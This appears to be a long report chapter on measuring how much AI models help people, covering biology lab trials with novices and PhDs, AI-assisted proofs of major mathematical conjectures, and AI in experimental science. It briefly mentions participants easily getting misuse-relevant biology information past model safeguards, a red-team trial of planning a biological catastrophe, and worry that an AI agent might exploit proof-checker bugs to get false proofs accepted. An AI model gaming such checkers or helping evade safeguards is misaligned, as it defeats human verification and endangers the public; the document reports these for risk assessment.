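The observations were more informative than the scores. In an early version of the study, a ChatGPT model that could handle video and audio repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. People using o1 said its long answers slowed them down. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that such studies should record in detail where people succeed and fail, instead of aiming for statistical significance. Researchers can learn from such records how a model helps, but a study of ten people is too small to show whether the help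 is large enough to matter.

### Active Site's trial

Active Site, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities in synthetic biology, ran a much larger trial from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 153 novices. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

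Active Site randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. These included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with their safety classifiers turned off. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before learning which group they were in.

The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from judged whether it met the standard.

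The five tasks together resemble the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Active Site used a virus that can't reproduce on its own. Before the trial, it chose as its main measure the share of people who completed all three core tasks. The rounded figures in the table come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | With models | Internet only |
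|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Measuring the amount of RNA | 10% | 7% |

Only four people with models and five without them completed the core tasks. If models made no difference, the group with models would do at least this well about 76% of the time.

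The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells. People with AI models succeeded more often and about six days sooner, though the difference in success rates was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). The difference was significant among those who attended nearly every session (80% against 63%, p = 0.025). But that comparison leaves out 25 people, and the researchers analyzed several tasks in two ways, so one p-value this low could easily be due to chance.

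Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of these steps, a larger share of the group with models completed the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because a few people who get far in a task raise their group's figures for every step they complete. In an analysis that accounted for the order of the steps, the estimated probability of a real benefit was 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

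### What the result can and can't rule out

There were only nine successes in total, and if two more people with models had finished, their group would have been ahead, at 7.8%. The model group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. On this measure alone, models could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model to get a more precise estimate. The model uses the results on each task to inform the estimates for the others, and allows for differences in individual skill. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate by 1.42 on a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) and by 1.32 on the core sequence (0.69 to 2.35).

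With only the internet, 6.6% of novices succeeded. At that baseline, the estimate for the core sequence implies that about 9 in 100 would succeed with a model. The interval runs from about 5 in 100, which would mean that models slightly reduce success, to about 15 in 100, which would mean that they help substantially.

The trial was less informative than planned because the tasks were so hard. Active Site had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but the observed rate in the internet-only group was 6.6%. At that rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate to about 12%.

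The upper limits are more useful, because they are all below 2.8, the most uplift Anthropic considered acceptable when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The comparison is rough, because Active Site supplied the materials and equipment. Even so, if the result had been available then, it would have been better evidence about novices in a laboratory than anything Anthropic had.

Active Site published the trial in February 2026, when stronger models were already available. Luca Righetti, a co-author, writes in an essay for METR that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Righetti therefore proposes running such trials about twice a year, to check whether the quicker tests that developers run on each model still predict anything about laboratory work.

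### Bad advice and missing skills

The people with models sent them an average of 23 prompts a day, yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to think the models were less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. People who used models more heavily did no better at growing cells.

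YouTube's popularity fits the idea that novices mainly lacked hands-on, tacit knowledge. A video can show how to hold and move equipment in a way that text can't. Some participants may also have used the models badly. 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph could help a model identify what had gone wrong.

The models also often recommended the wrong materials in the DNA task. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than people without them, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

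*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, for SecureBio and RAND) analyzed the participants' conversations with the models. It found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. The result for mid-2025 models may therefore not hold for newer ones, but better advice will make less difference if the novices mainly lacked hands-on practice.

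Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) of SecureBio go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that people rely too much on attackers' lack of laboratory experience to prevent misuse, because the simplest route requires only basic skills. Active Site's trial partly supports them. More than half of the novices working without AI models learned to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult without a teacher. But only 12% of that group produced the virus, even though they were given a laboratory and materials.

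### What forecasters expected

Before Active Site had results, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict what the results would be. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the median forecasts for the share of people who would complete all three core tasks.

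| | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The forecasters expected 27% of the people with models, or about 21, to complete the core tasks, but only four did.

The forecasters were less clearly wrong about uplift. The ratio between their median forecasts, about 2.3, is just inside the interval that Hong and colleagues estimated for the core tasks. The virology experts' forecasts of the success rates were the least accurate, but they implied a ratio almost identical to the central estimate of 1.32. The trial is therefore better evidence that the forecasters overestimated novices than that they overestimated the models.

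The result changed their views on risk only slightly. Their median estimate of the chance that a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 would lead to at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it.

The forecasters would have taken a large uplift more seriously. They put the risk at 0.7% if, in a repeat trial, 25% of people with models succeeded and 5% of those without them did. But they didn't expect such a result soon. Their median forecast was that 7% of the group with models would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 one. They made these forecasts before Rodriguez and colleagues reported that newer models gave better advice.

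### Much larger gains at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices with models from about the same period as Active Site's and got a very different result. Scale AI and SecureBio gave the novices eight sets of biology problems, including the Virology Capabilities Test, to solve at a computer. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

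Of the 57 participants, ten came from fields such as English and philosophy. They worked through the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and did longer tasks that required programming, usually one each. The longest allowed up to 13 hours.

Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. But the experts had no models and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time.

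The models often scored higher alone than the novices did when using them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the novices weren't getting the best help the models could give. Trials with human participants can therefore understate what a model could do for a more skillful user or on its own.

The ratio of 4.16 and Active Site's 1.42 are not directly comparable, because a ratio can be large only when the success rate without a model is low. In Active Site's trial, 55% of people grew cells without a model, so even a 100% success rate with one would have been only 1.8 times as high. Several of the computer tests count an answer as correct only if every part is right, which lowers the success rate without a model and leaves much more room for improvement.

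A low starting rate doesn't fully explain the difference between the test and laboratory results. The core laboratory tasks also had a low starting rate, which left room for a fifteenfold increase, but the estimate for those tasks makes a fourfold increase unlikely. A more important reason is probably that experts wrote the test questions, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to notice what is going wrong, describe it to the model and then carry out the advice.

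*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, also suggests that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work. Automation could reduce this difference, because the user needs less practical skill when a robot handles the materials. The review describes three experiments in which programs written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high directed a laboratory robot to assemble DNA correctly.

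### Trials with PhD-level biologists

Anthropic has tested trained biologists only on written work. In one series of trials, people with PhD-level training wrote a complete protocol for recovering a difficult virus. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any of which would probably ruin the procedure.

| Model used | Time allowed | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | 9.6 |
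| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 days | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview without a person | – | 4.0 |

In the system card for Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported that people with the model scored 1.97 times as high as people with only the internet. The company had decided in advance that a ratio above 2, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures, would be an important sign of growing capability. With only about ten people in each group, the trial was too small to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

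The ratio also understates the improvement over Opus 4, whose uplift was 1.82. The internet-only group in the Opus 4.5 trial had twice as much time as the one in the Opus 4 trial and scored higher, which lowers the ratio. The published figures imply that Opus 4 raised the average score by about 22 percentage points and Opus 4.5 by about 33.

With Mythos Preview, tested in April 2026, the average fell to 4.3 critical failures, which would have met the standard set for Opus 4.5. But Anthropic now considered a result notable only if the average was below 1.8, because the protocol was for a known virus and had already been published. The stricter standard is reasonable, since a protocol with two critical failures still doesn't work, but pass/fail results alone don't show the improvement between the two models.

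These trials are too small to rank similar models. In the Mythos Preview trial, 12 people used that model, ten used Opus 4.6 and six had only the internet. People using Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than those using the older Opus 4.5, perhaps because they had less time or by chance. Still, the overall decline in critical errors since Claude 3.7 Sonnet is large, and Anthropic reported that protocols written with Mythos Preview were significantly better than those written with only the internet.

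Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best attempt had two critical failures. Anthropic cautions that even experts would find a perfect protocol difficult to carry out.

In a separate trial, ten PhD-level biologists had up to 16 hours to plan a biological catastrophe with Mythos Preview. Graders judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. They noticed that the model sometimes developed a participant's unworkable idea in detail without questioning it.

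The results for beneficial work were more impressive. In the crop-protection exercise, Anthropic paired each of six PhD-level biologists with someone skilled at using language models. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. With Mythos 5, two of the three nonspecialist teams outperformed all three specialist teams. Expert graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, and the teams did it in 16 hours.

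When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists did slightly better, but graders could not reliably tell which teams had specialists. This is some evidence that the model can make up for a lack of specialist knowledge, at least in planning. The evidence that it saves time is weaker, because no team worked without a model. The 72.5 days is therefore a guess, and the programmers in METR's 2025 trial guessed badly about their own work.

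### Novices or experts?

Researchers disagree about whom these trials should study. The main argument for studying novices is that there are so many of them. Suppose a country has 1,500 people for every biology PhD, and that people with and without the PhD are equally likely to want to cause mass harm. Would-be attackers without a PhD would then outnumber those with one by about 1,500 to one, so the PhDs would be the greater danger only if each was about 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice. A gap that large is possible while novices almost never succeed, but it becomes less likely as models improve novices' chances.

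People who want to study experts reply that novice trials detect danger too late. An expert knows what to ask and can recognize a bad answer, so a new model will probably be useful to experts before it is useful to novices. By the time a trial finds that novices can do dangerous work with a model's help, experts may have had that help for years. Past attackers have also had training. Members of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons, had graduate degrees in science, and a senior biodefense researcher probably carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States.

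Several experts who tried Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least, though one warned that people may not notice mistakes outside their own field. Anthropic later observed that Mythos 5.1 users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors. These observations suggest that people with some training but important gaps in their knowledge might gain the most, because they have a lot to learn and can recognize some of the bad advice. Active Site found no effect of previous biology experience on how much models helped with growing cells, but everyone in its trial was close to a beginner.

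By mid-2026, nobody had published a controlled trial of experienced biologists doing laboratory work with and without AI, and none appears to have come out since. Righetti expects such trials to be much harder to run than Active Site's, which cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Experts are harder to recruit, success in original research is harder to define, and work on dangerous topics needs closer supervision.

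Experts also differ more from one another than beginners do, so a trial of experts would need either more participants or a different design. For example, each expert could do one task with a model and a similar task without it. This would remove most of the effect of differences between people, but only if researchers could find two equally difficult tasks.

The lack of such a trial leaves gaps in the evidence on both usefulness and danger. Experienced scientists produce most research, so a trial of beginners is weak evidence of how much more research a model makes possible. Developers also have no laboratory evidence to use when judging how dangerous experts could be with a model's help. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* finds that Anthropic relied mostly on experts and others trying out the model and reporting its weaknesses when it concluded that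 the model fell short on novel weapons.

### What carries over between research and misuse

Practical skill and troubleshooting carry over almost completely between beneficial and harmful uses. If a model helps a beginner grow cells in fewer attempts, it helps equally whatever the cells are for. Bad advice about DNA also wastes time in either case. Other features of the trials apply much more to one use than the other.

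**Help from other people.** Active Site blocked email, messaging and posting on forums. An attacker who has to keep a plan secret faces similar limits, but a student can usually ask a supervisor. A model may therefore help a lone attacker more than a student, who already has help from other people.

Scientists usually have the materials and equipment they need, but an attacker would have to get them without attracting attention. The same uplift in the laboratory could therefore raise a student's chance of success by more than an attacker's.

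**Refusals.** Active Site's result applies to people whom safety classifiers don't stop. This includes many people doing legitimate work, but an attacker would have to get around the classifiers or use a model without them. That may not have been very hard in 2025. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse, despite the models' safeguards.

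Active Site paid its participants by the hour, with a bonus for finishing the trial, and gave them eight weeks. The results could therefore understate how much a model would help a more determined person, such as an attacker or a scientist whose career depended on the result.

A research plan with a serious mistake can still save a scientist weeks of reading, because other people will check and revise it, but an attack plan with one critical mistake fails unless the attacker finds and corrects it. Graders could therefore be impressed by the crop-protection plans that people wrote with Mythos 5 and still find critical gaps in every attack plan, even if the model was equally good at both. A model can be useful for research before it is dangerous, but this becomes less true as models make fewer mistakes or get better at finding them.

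## From olympiad problems to famous conjectures, 2025–2026

Mathematics has provided the clearest evidence that AI models can do original research. A computer can check a proof line by line, so a model that makes many mistakes is still useful if it eventually produces a proof that passes. This is much less true of a laboratory protocol. In July 2025, the best models reached gold-medal scores in a contest for high-school students. In November 2026, a mathematician working with an AI model proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.

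### From contest problems to open ones

Google DeepMind's specialized systems fell one point short of gold at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, after people translated the problems for them. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) recounts that a year later, general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal standard. Each solved five of the six problems in ordinary language within the contest's time limits.

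Contest problems have known solutions that a strong student can find in an hour or two. An open problem may be beyond every existing method, and nobody can tell the solver which approach is promising. Gold medals were therefore weak evidence that models could do research. Stronger evidence came ten months later, when a model disproved a famous conjecture.

The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n. In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős found that a carefully scaled grid does slightly better, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better. The maximum would then be n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows.

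In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture by Erdős. For infinitely many values of n, some arrangements have at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

Erdős's grid corresponds to the numbers a + bi, where a and b are integers and i is the square root of −1. Adding a number of size 1 moves a point one unit, so a number system with many such numbers can produce many pairs of points one unit apart. The model used a series of increasingly complicated number systems that contain far more numbers of size 1. Specialists already knew how to build these systems, and using them on this problem was not entirely new. The new step was to let the systems become more complicated without limit.

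OpenAI had given the model a collection of Erdős's problems. The model produced the mathematics of this proof in one attempt, and people then improved the explanation with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Nine mathematicians checked the argument and published a simpler version in Alon, Bloom and colleagues' *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), which calls one part of the original "unnecessarily subtle". The model had balanced the number of primes it used against the complexity of the number systems, but earlier work had shown that it could use as many primes as needed. Sawin also found a simpler version that needs only one prime. Timothy Gowers, one of the nine, wrote that he would have recommended the result to the field's leading journal without hesitation if a person had submitted it. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement how many of the other problems the model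 solved.

### A counterexample that anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. The conjecture was that if a map always gives different outputs for two different inputs that are close enough together, it gives different outputs for any two different inputs, however far apart.

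In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a map that breaks this rule. It turns x, y and z into three new numbers:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0). The first is easy to confirm because every term containing x or y is zero. The remaining step is to calculate the map's Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches space around a point. The determinant is −2 everywhere, so it is never zero, which means nearby inputs always give different outputs.

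*A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog *What's new*, notes that this check is extremely quick, but a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the map because more than a thousand terms have to cancel at once. Tao also gives a simpler explanation of why three inputs share an output. A cubic polynomial usually has three roots, so there are three ways to factor it into a linear and a quadratic polynomial. Tao used a chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm some of the calculations.

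Alpöge had used Claude Fable 5, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. The announcement credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude with work leading to the counterexample. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed the result with the proof-checking program Isabelle, and others confirmed it with Lean on the day of the announcement. The conjecture is still open for maps of two variables.

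### Ten thousand agents and a dispute over credit

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and people use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. Mathematicians wanted to know whether the equations can "blow up", meaning a fluid that starts out moving smoothly reaches infinite speed in finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

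On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an internal system had proved that smooth solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion, can break down. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth outside force acts on it. A vortex forms, spirals inward, and becomes thinner and faster without limit, although its total energy stays finite.

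OpenAI's staff directed the search in several ways:

- They began on September 1 with all the open Millennium problems, and asked separate groups of agents to prove and to disprove that the equations always behave smoothly.
- Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this result.
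- They used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

The successful group had about 10,000 agents and took 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then needed 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

Across all the problems, the agents produced about 300 billion tokens (units of text, typically a few characters long). The software developer Simon Willison calculated that these would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. At that price, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

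OpenAI had started work on its proof after hearing a rumor that it later connected to Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. The two had used several companies' models to extend a method developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had proved blowup for fluids without viscosity under a smooth outside force, which Tao (2026) called "a remarkable achievement". They published their proof the same day as OpenAI's, much earlier than planned.

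Buckmaster had put drafts of this work into Codex. He asked OpenAI whether its model had been trained on them, but did not claim that it had. He thought a model given only the problem statement would be unlikely to choose the version with an outside force. OpenAI replied that it had assigned every official version of the problem to some group of agents, and that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before publication. It acknowledged that the pair had reached their published result first, but could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models.

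The dispute affects how much originality to credit to the model, but not whether the proof is correct. A model that had learned the right approach from other people's drafts would have had an easier task. Axios also raised the question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work. If they can't, models will be less useful to them than their abilities suggest.

### The Riemann hypothesis

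Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and mathematicians have a good formula for estimating how many primes there are below any number x. The Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize Problem, implies that the error in this estimate grows no faster than about √x × log x.

AI models made quick progress on the Riemann hypothesis. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove it but had found a new result while trying. In October, AI proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and human experts worked through the argument, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis on November 20.

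By his own account, Alpöge started the search in an easier setting and then steered it toward one where two ideas might be combined. Near the end, Claude made a suggestion that he considers crucial, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, more than any person could read, so confidence in it depends on the checking.

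The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers checked it within a day. They confirmed that:

1. the formal statement of the hypothesis was right. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had examined it.
2. the code compiled without errors. Dozens of people ran it and got the same output.
3. the code proved that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
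4. every step of the proof was valid. Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

Formal proof checkers can themselves contain bugs. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that AI models found a number of them in Lean and other checkers that year. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug to get a false proof accepted, although Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless asked to. In response, he built a checker that is mathematically proven not to accept false proofs. The volunteers used it on the Riemann proof.

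A formal check can show that a theorem is true without helping anyone understand why. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. On the day of the announcement, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new results by how well people had "digested" them. He put the Riemann proof last and ranked highest a proof about fluids without viscosity, which Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had written for human readers with heavy AI assistance.

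### Why mathematics moved first

When answers are easy to check, developers can train models on problems that a computer can grade, and researchers can quickly discard wrong answers. Models have also made formal checking much easier. In August 2026, Claude agents wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in eleven days. Anthropic reports that people wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem.

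When checking is cheap, a developer can also run many attempts at once. If each attempt has a chance p of being right, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each independent attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% for 1,000 attempts and more than 99.99% for 10,000. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages, so their attempts were not independent. Exchanging messages can speed up a search by spreading good ideas, but it can also spread bad ones.

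Mathematics also needs no laboratory. Ten thousand agents can try ten thousand arguments in an afternoon, but a biologist would have to grow cells to test each of their ten thousand suggestions. Even after eight weeks in a laboratory, most of Active Site's novices hadn't finished the core tasks.

### Internal and public models

Only one of these four results came from a model that the public could use at the time.

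| Result (2026) | Model | Available to the public? | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance, May | Unnamed OpenAI model | No | Nine mathematicians |
| Jacobian conjecture, July | Claude Fable 5 | Yes | A short calculation |
| Navier–Stokes, September | Unnamed OpenAI model | No | Lean |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Internal version of Claude | No | Lean and other checkers |

This makes the gap hard to measure, because published danger findings often concern different models. On September 3, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level for hacking. Five days later, it announced that a model "significantly more capable" than Astra had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Comparing that proof with Astra's danger rating would make the gap look wider than it is, because the proof came from a stronger model.

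What a model can do also depends on how much computing power it is given, so a test for dangerous capabilities run on a modest budget can't show what the same model could do with 10,000 agents and several million dollars.

The difference between internal and public models may be smaller than it appears in the table. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system in which many copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a public model, worked on the unit distance problem without internet access. After 15 rounds, the system produced a 22-page draft with the same central structure as the proof from OpenAI's internal model. But the researchers ran it after OpenAI's announcement, so they already knew that AI could solve the problem, and OpenAI's model had found its proof without such an elaborate system.

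### Success without a reliable checker

OpenAI argued in May that the abilities behind the unit distance proof, such as keeping a long argument coherent and connecting distant fields, would also be useful in biology, physics, engineering and medicine. This is more plausible because the model was general-purpose and had no special training for mathematics, but the announcement included no test of the claim.

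When nobody can check answers reliably, the model's own accuracy matters most. The next table uses invented numbers to show the chance that an accepted answer is right if the checker accepts every right answer and some wrong ones.

| Share of wrong answers accepted | Model is right 1 time in 1,000 | Model is right half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 9% | 99% |
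| 10% | 1% | 91% |

Both models are useful with a perfect checker, although the first needs many more attempts. If a reviewer accepts one wrong answer in ten, almost all of the first model's accepted answers are wrong. A famous proof found by thousands of agents could have come from either kind of model, so we can't infer much from it about how far to trust a single answer that nobody can check.

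In METR's 2025 trial, models that did well on automatically scored tasks slowed down experienced programmers, who had to judge the code by standards that no automatic test covered. Mathematics has some of the same difficulty, because a proof checker can't judge whether an explanation is clear or a problem is worth solving. Thomas Bloom, one of the nine mathematicians who checked the unit distance proof, asked whether it had taught people anything new about the problem and answered "a moderated yes".

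## Help with experimental science, 2025–2026

A new drug, unlike a mathematical proof, has to be tested in a laboratory. In biology, chemistry and medicine, models can therefore generate ideas much faster than laboratories can test them. Laboratory tests confirmed some of these ideas in 2025 and 2026. Most scientists in a large survey reported that AI saved them time, but there is much less evidence that it helped them make more discoveries.

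### GPT-5 and a cloning protocol

OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes an experiment with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up. GPT-5 had to improve molecular cloning, a common procedure in which scientists join pieces of DNA and put them into bacteria, which copy the DNA. The goal was to get as many correct clones as possible from a fixed amount of DNA.

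For the joining step, GPT-5 proposed 8 to 10 variations at a time. Scientists tested them, counted the resulting bacterial colonies and gave GPT-5 the best results before it proposed the next batch. They tested 44 variations over five rounds. For the step that puts the DNA into the bacteria, they tested 13 variations in one round. The scientists answered GPT-5's questions but contributed no ideas, so the improvements came from the model.

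The best combination produced 79 times as many clones as the standard protocol. Most of the gain came from a simple change in how the scientists handled the bacteria, which improved the yield 36-fold and was similar to an approach others had already reported. The new joining step improved the yield 2.6-fold but was more original, because it used two proteins that, as far as OpenAI knew, nobody had combined in a laboratory method before. The company doesn't expect the new step to replace the standard method for most purposes, because the standard method is simpler and more robust.

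The scientists measured each variation only once in the first tests, so some were likely to look good by luck. Even if none of the 44 variations had made any difference, the best would have looked about 2.2 standard deviations better than average by chance. When the scientists retested the top eight, many showed smaller effects. They then repeated the final comparison three times, so a gain as large as 79-fold is unlikely to be luck.

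The problem suited a model unusually well because it had a clear score and each round took only a day or two. OpenAI also dropped the standard method's restriction to one tube and one temperature, which left room for improvement. No group of scientists tried to improve the protocol without GPT-5, so the study measured how much the protocol improved, but not how much the model added to what people could have done without it. Getting 79 times as many clones helps most in projects that need huge collections of them and hardly at all in projects that already had enough, so it doesn't make research 79 times faster.

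OpenAI chose a harmless system for the experiment and also used the results in its biosecurity assessments.

### Choosing which ideas to test

Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, works at an earlier stage of research, proposing hypotheses and ways to test them once a scientist gives it a research goal. In one project, it suggested existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer, and some of them inhibited leukemia cells in the laboratory. Many drugs that work on cells in a dish fail in patients. Google's paper on the system called expert oversight and further laboratory confirmation essential, according to the trade publication R&D World.

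The co-scientist can produce far more hypotheses than a laboratory can test. Annalisa Pawlosky, a scientist on the project, told R&D World that the constraint was shifting from running experiments to choosing which ones to run. If one hypothesis in ten is correct, a laboratory that can test ten a month will find about one correct hypothesis a month, whether the model supplies a hundred or a thousand. If better selection raised the share of correct hypotheses among those tested to one in five, the laboratory would find about two a month.

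The co-scientist ranks its hypotheses using Elo ratings, like those of chess players, but bases them on automated comparisons, not experiments. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) gives a reason to be cautious about automated rankings in general. In the study, 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers, and automated evaluators agreed only weakly with the scientists' ratings.

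The scientists' ratings are also an imperfect standard. Evans found that the scientists favored ideas that resembled their own and cared more about whether an idea was probably true than whether it was new. Only about one scientist responded for every 18 papers in the study, and nobody tested whether the highly rated ideas were right.

### A model directing an automated laboratory

Robots can help a laboratory test more ideas. In a study published in February 2026, GPT-5 designed experiments to lower the cost of making a protein without living cells, and an automated laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks ran them. The laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures, compared with the 57 variations that people had tested by hand in the cloning study. OpenAI and Ginkgo reported a 40% reduction in cost. The study used one test protein, so the result may not apply to others.

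In Briefly's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks show how AI can accelerate scientific discovery*, Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, called designing the best experiment a "hard-hard problem", meaning that a solution is hard both to find and to verify. Automation helps with verification, but so far only for some kinds of experiment. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, said in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that some chemistry experiments can mostly be automated, but that work with animals is much harder to automate. Automated laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive.

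Robots don't yet match people's skill even at routine work. In the cloning study, one of GPT-5's early protocols gave a 2.13-fold improvement over the standard method when a robot carried it out, close to the 2.39-fold improvement when people did. But the robot got only about a tenth as many colonies as people did, which is enough for comparing protocols but not for producing many clones.

Companies and governments are investing in more laboratory capacity. According to DeepTech's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), Anthropic has built its own wet lab near San Francisco, and the US National Science Foundation gave Northwestern University $20 million for a laboratory that scientists can use remotely. The Northwestern laboratory is supposed to make and test more than 300,000 proteins in four years, or about 200 a day.

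### What 637 scientists reported

The broadest evidence comes from researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 15 million interactions with Gemini, cataloged more than 2,600 specialized scientific models and surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The survey covered all kinds of AI, including specialized models such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

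| Answer | Share of scientists |
|---|---|
| Use AI every day | 47% |
| AI saves them time | about 75% |
| Main bottleneck moved to a later stage of research in the past two years | 44% |
| Backlog of untested hypotheses grew | 41% |
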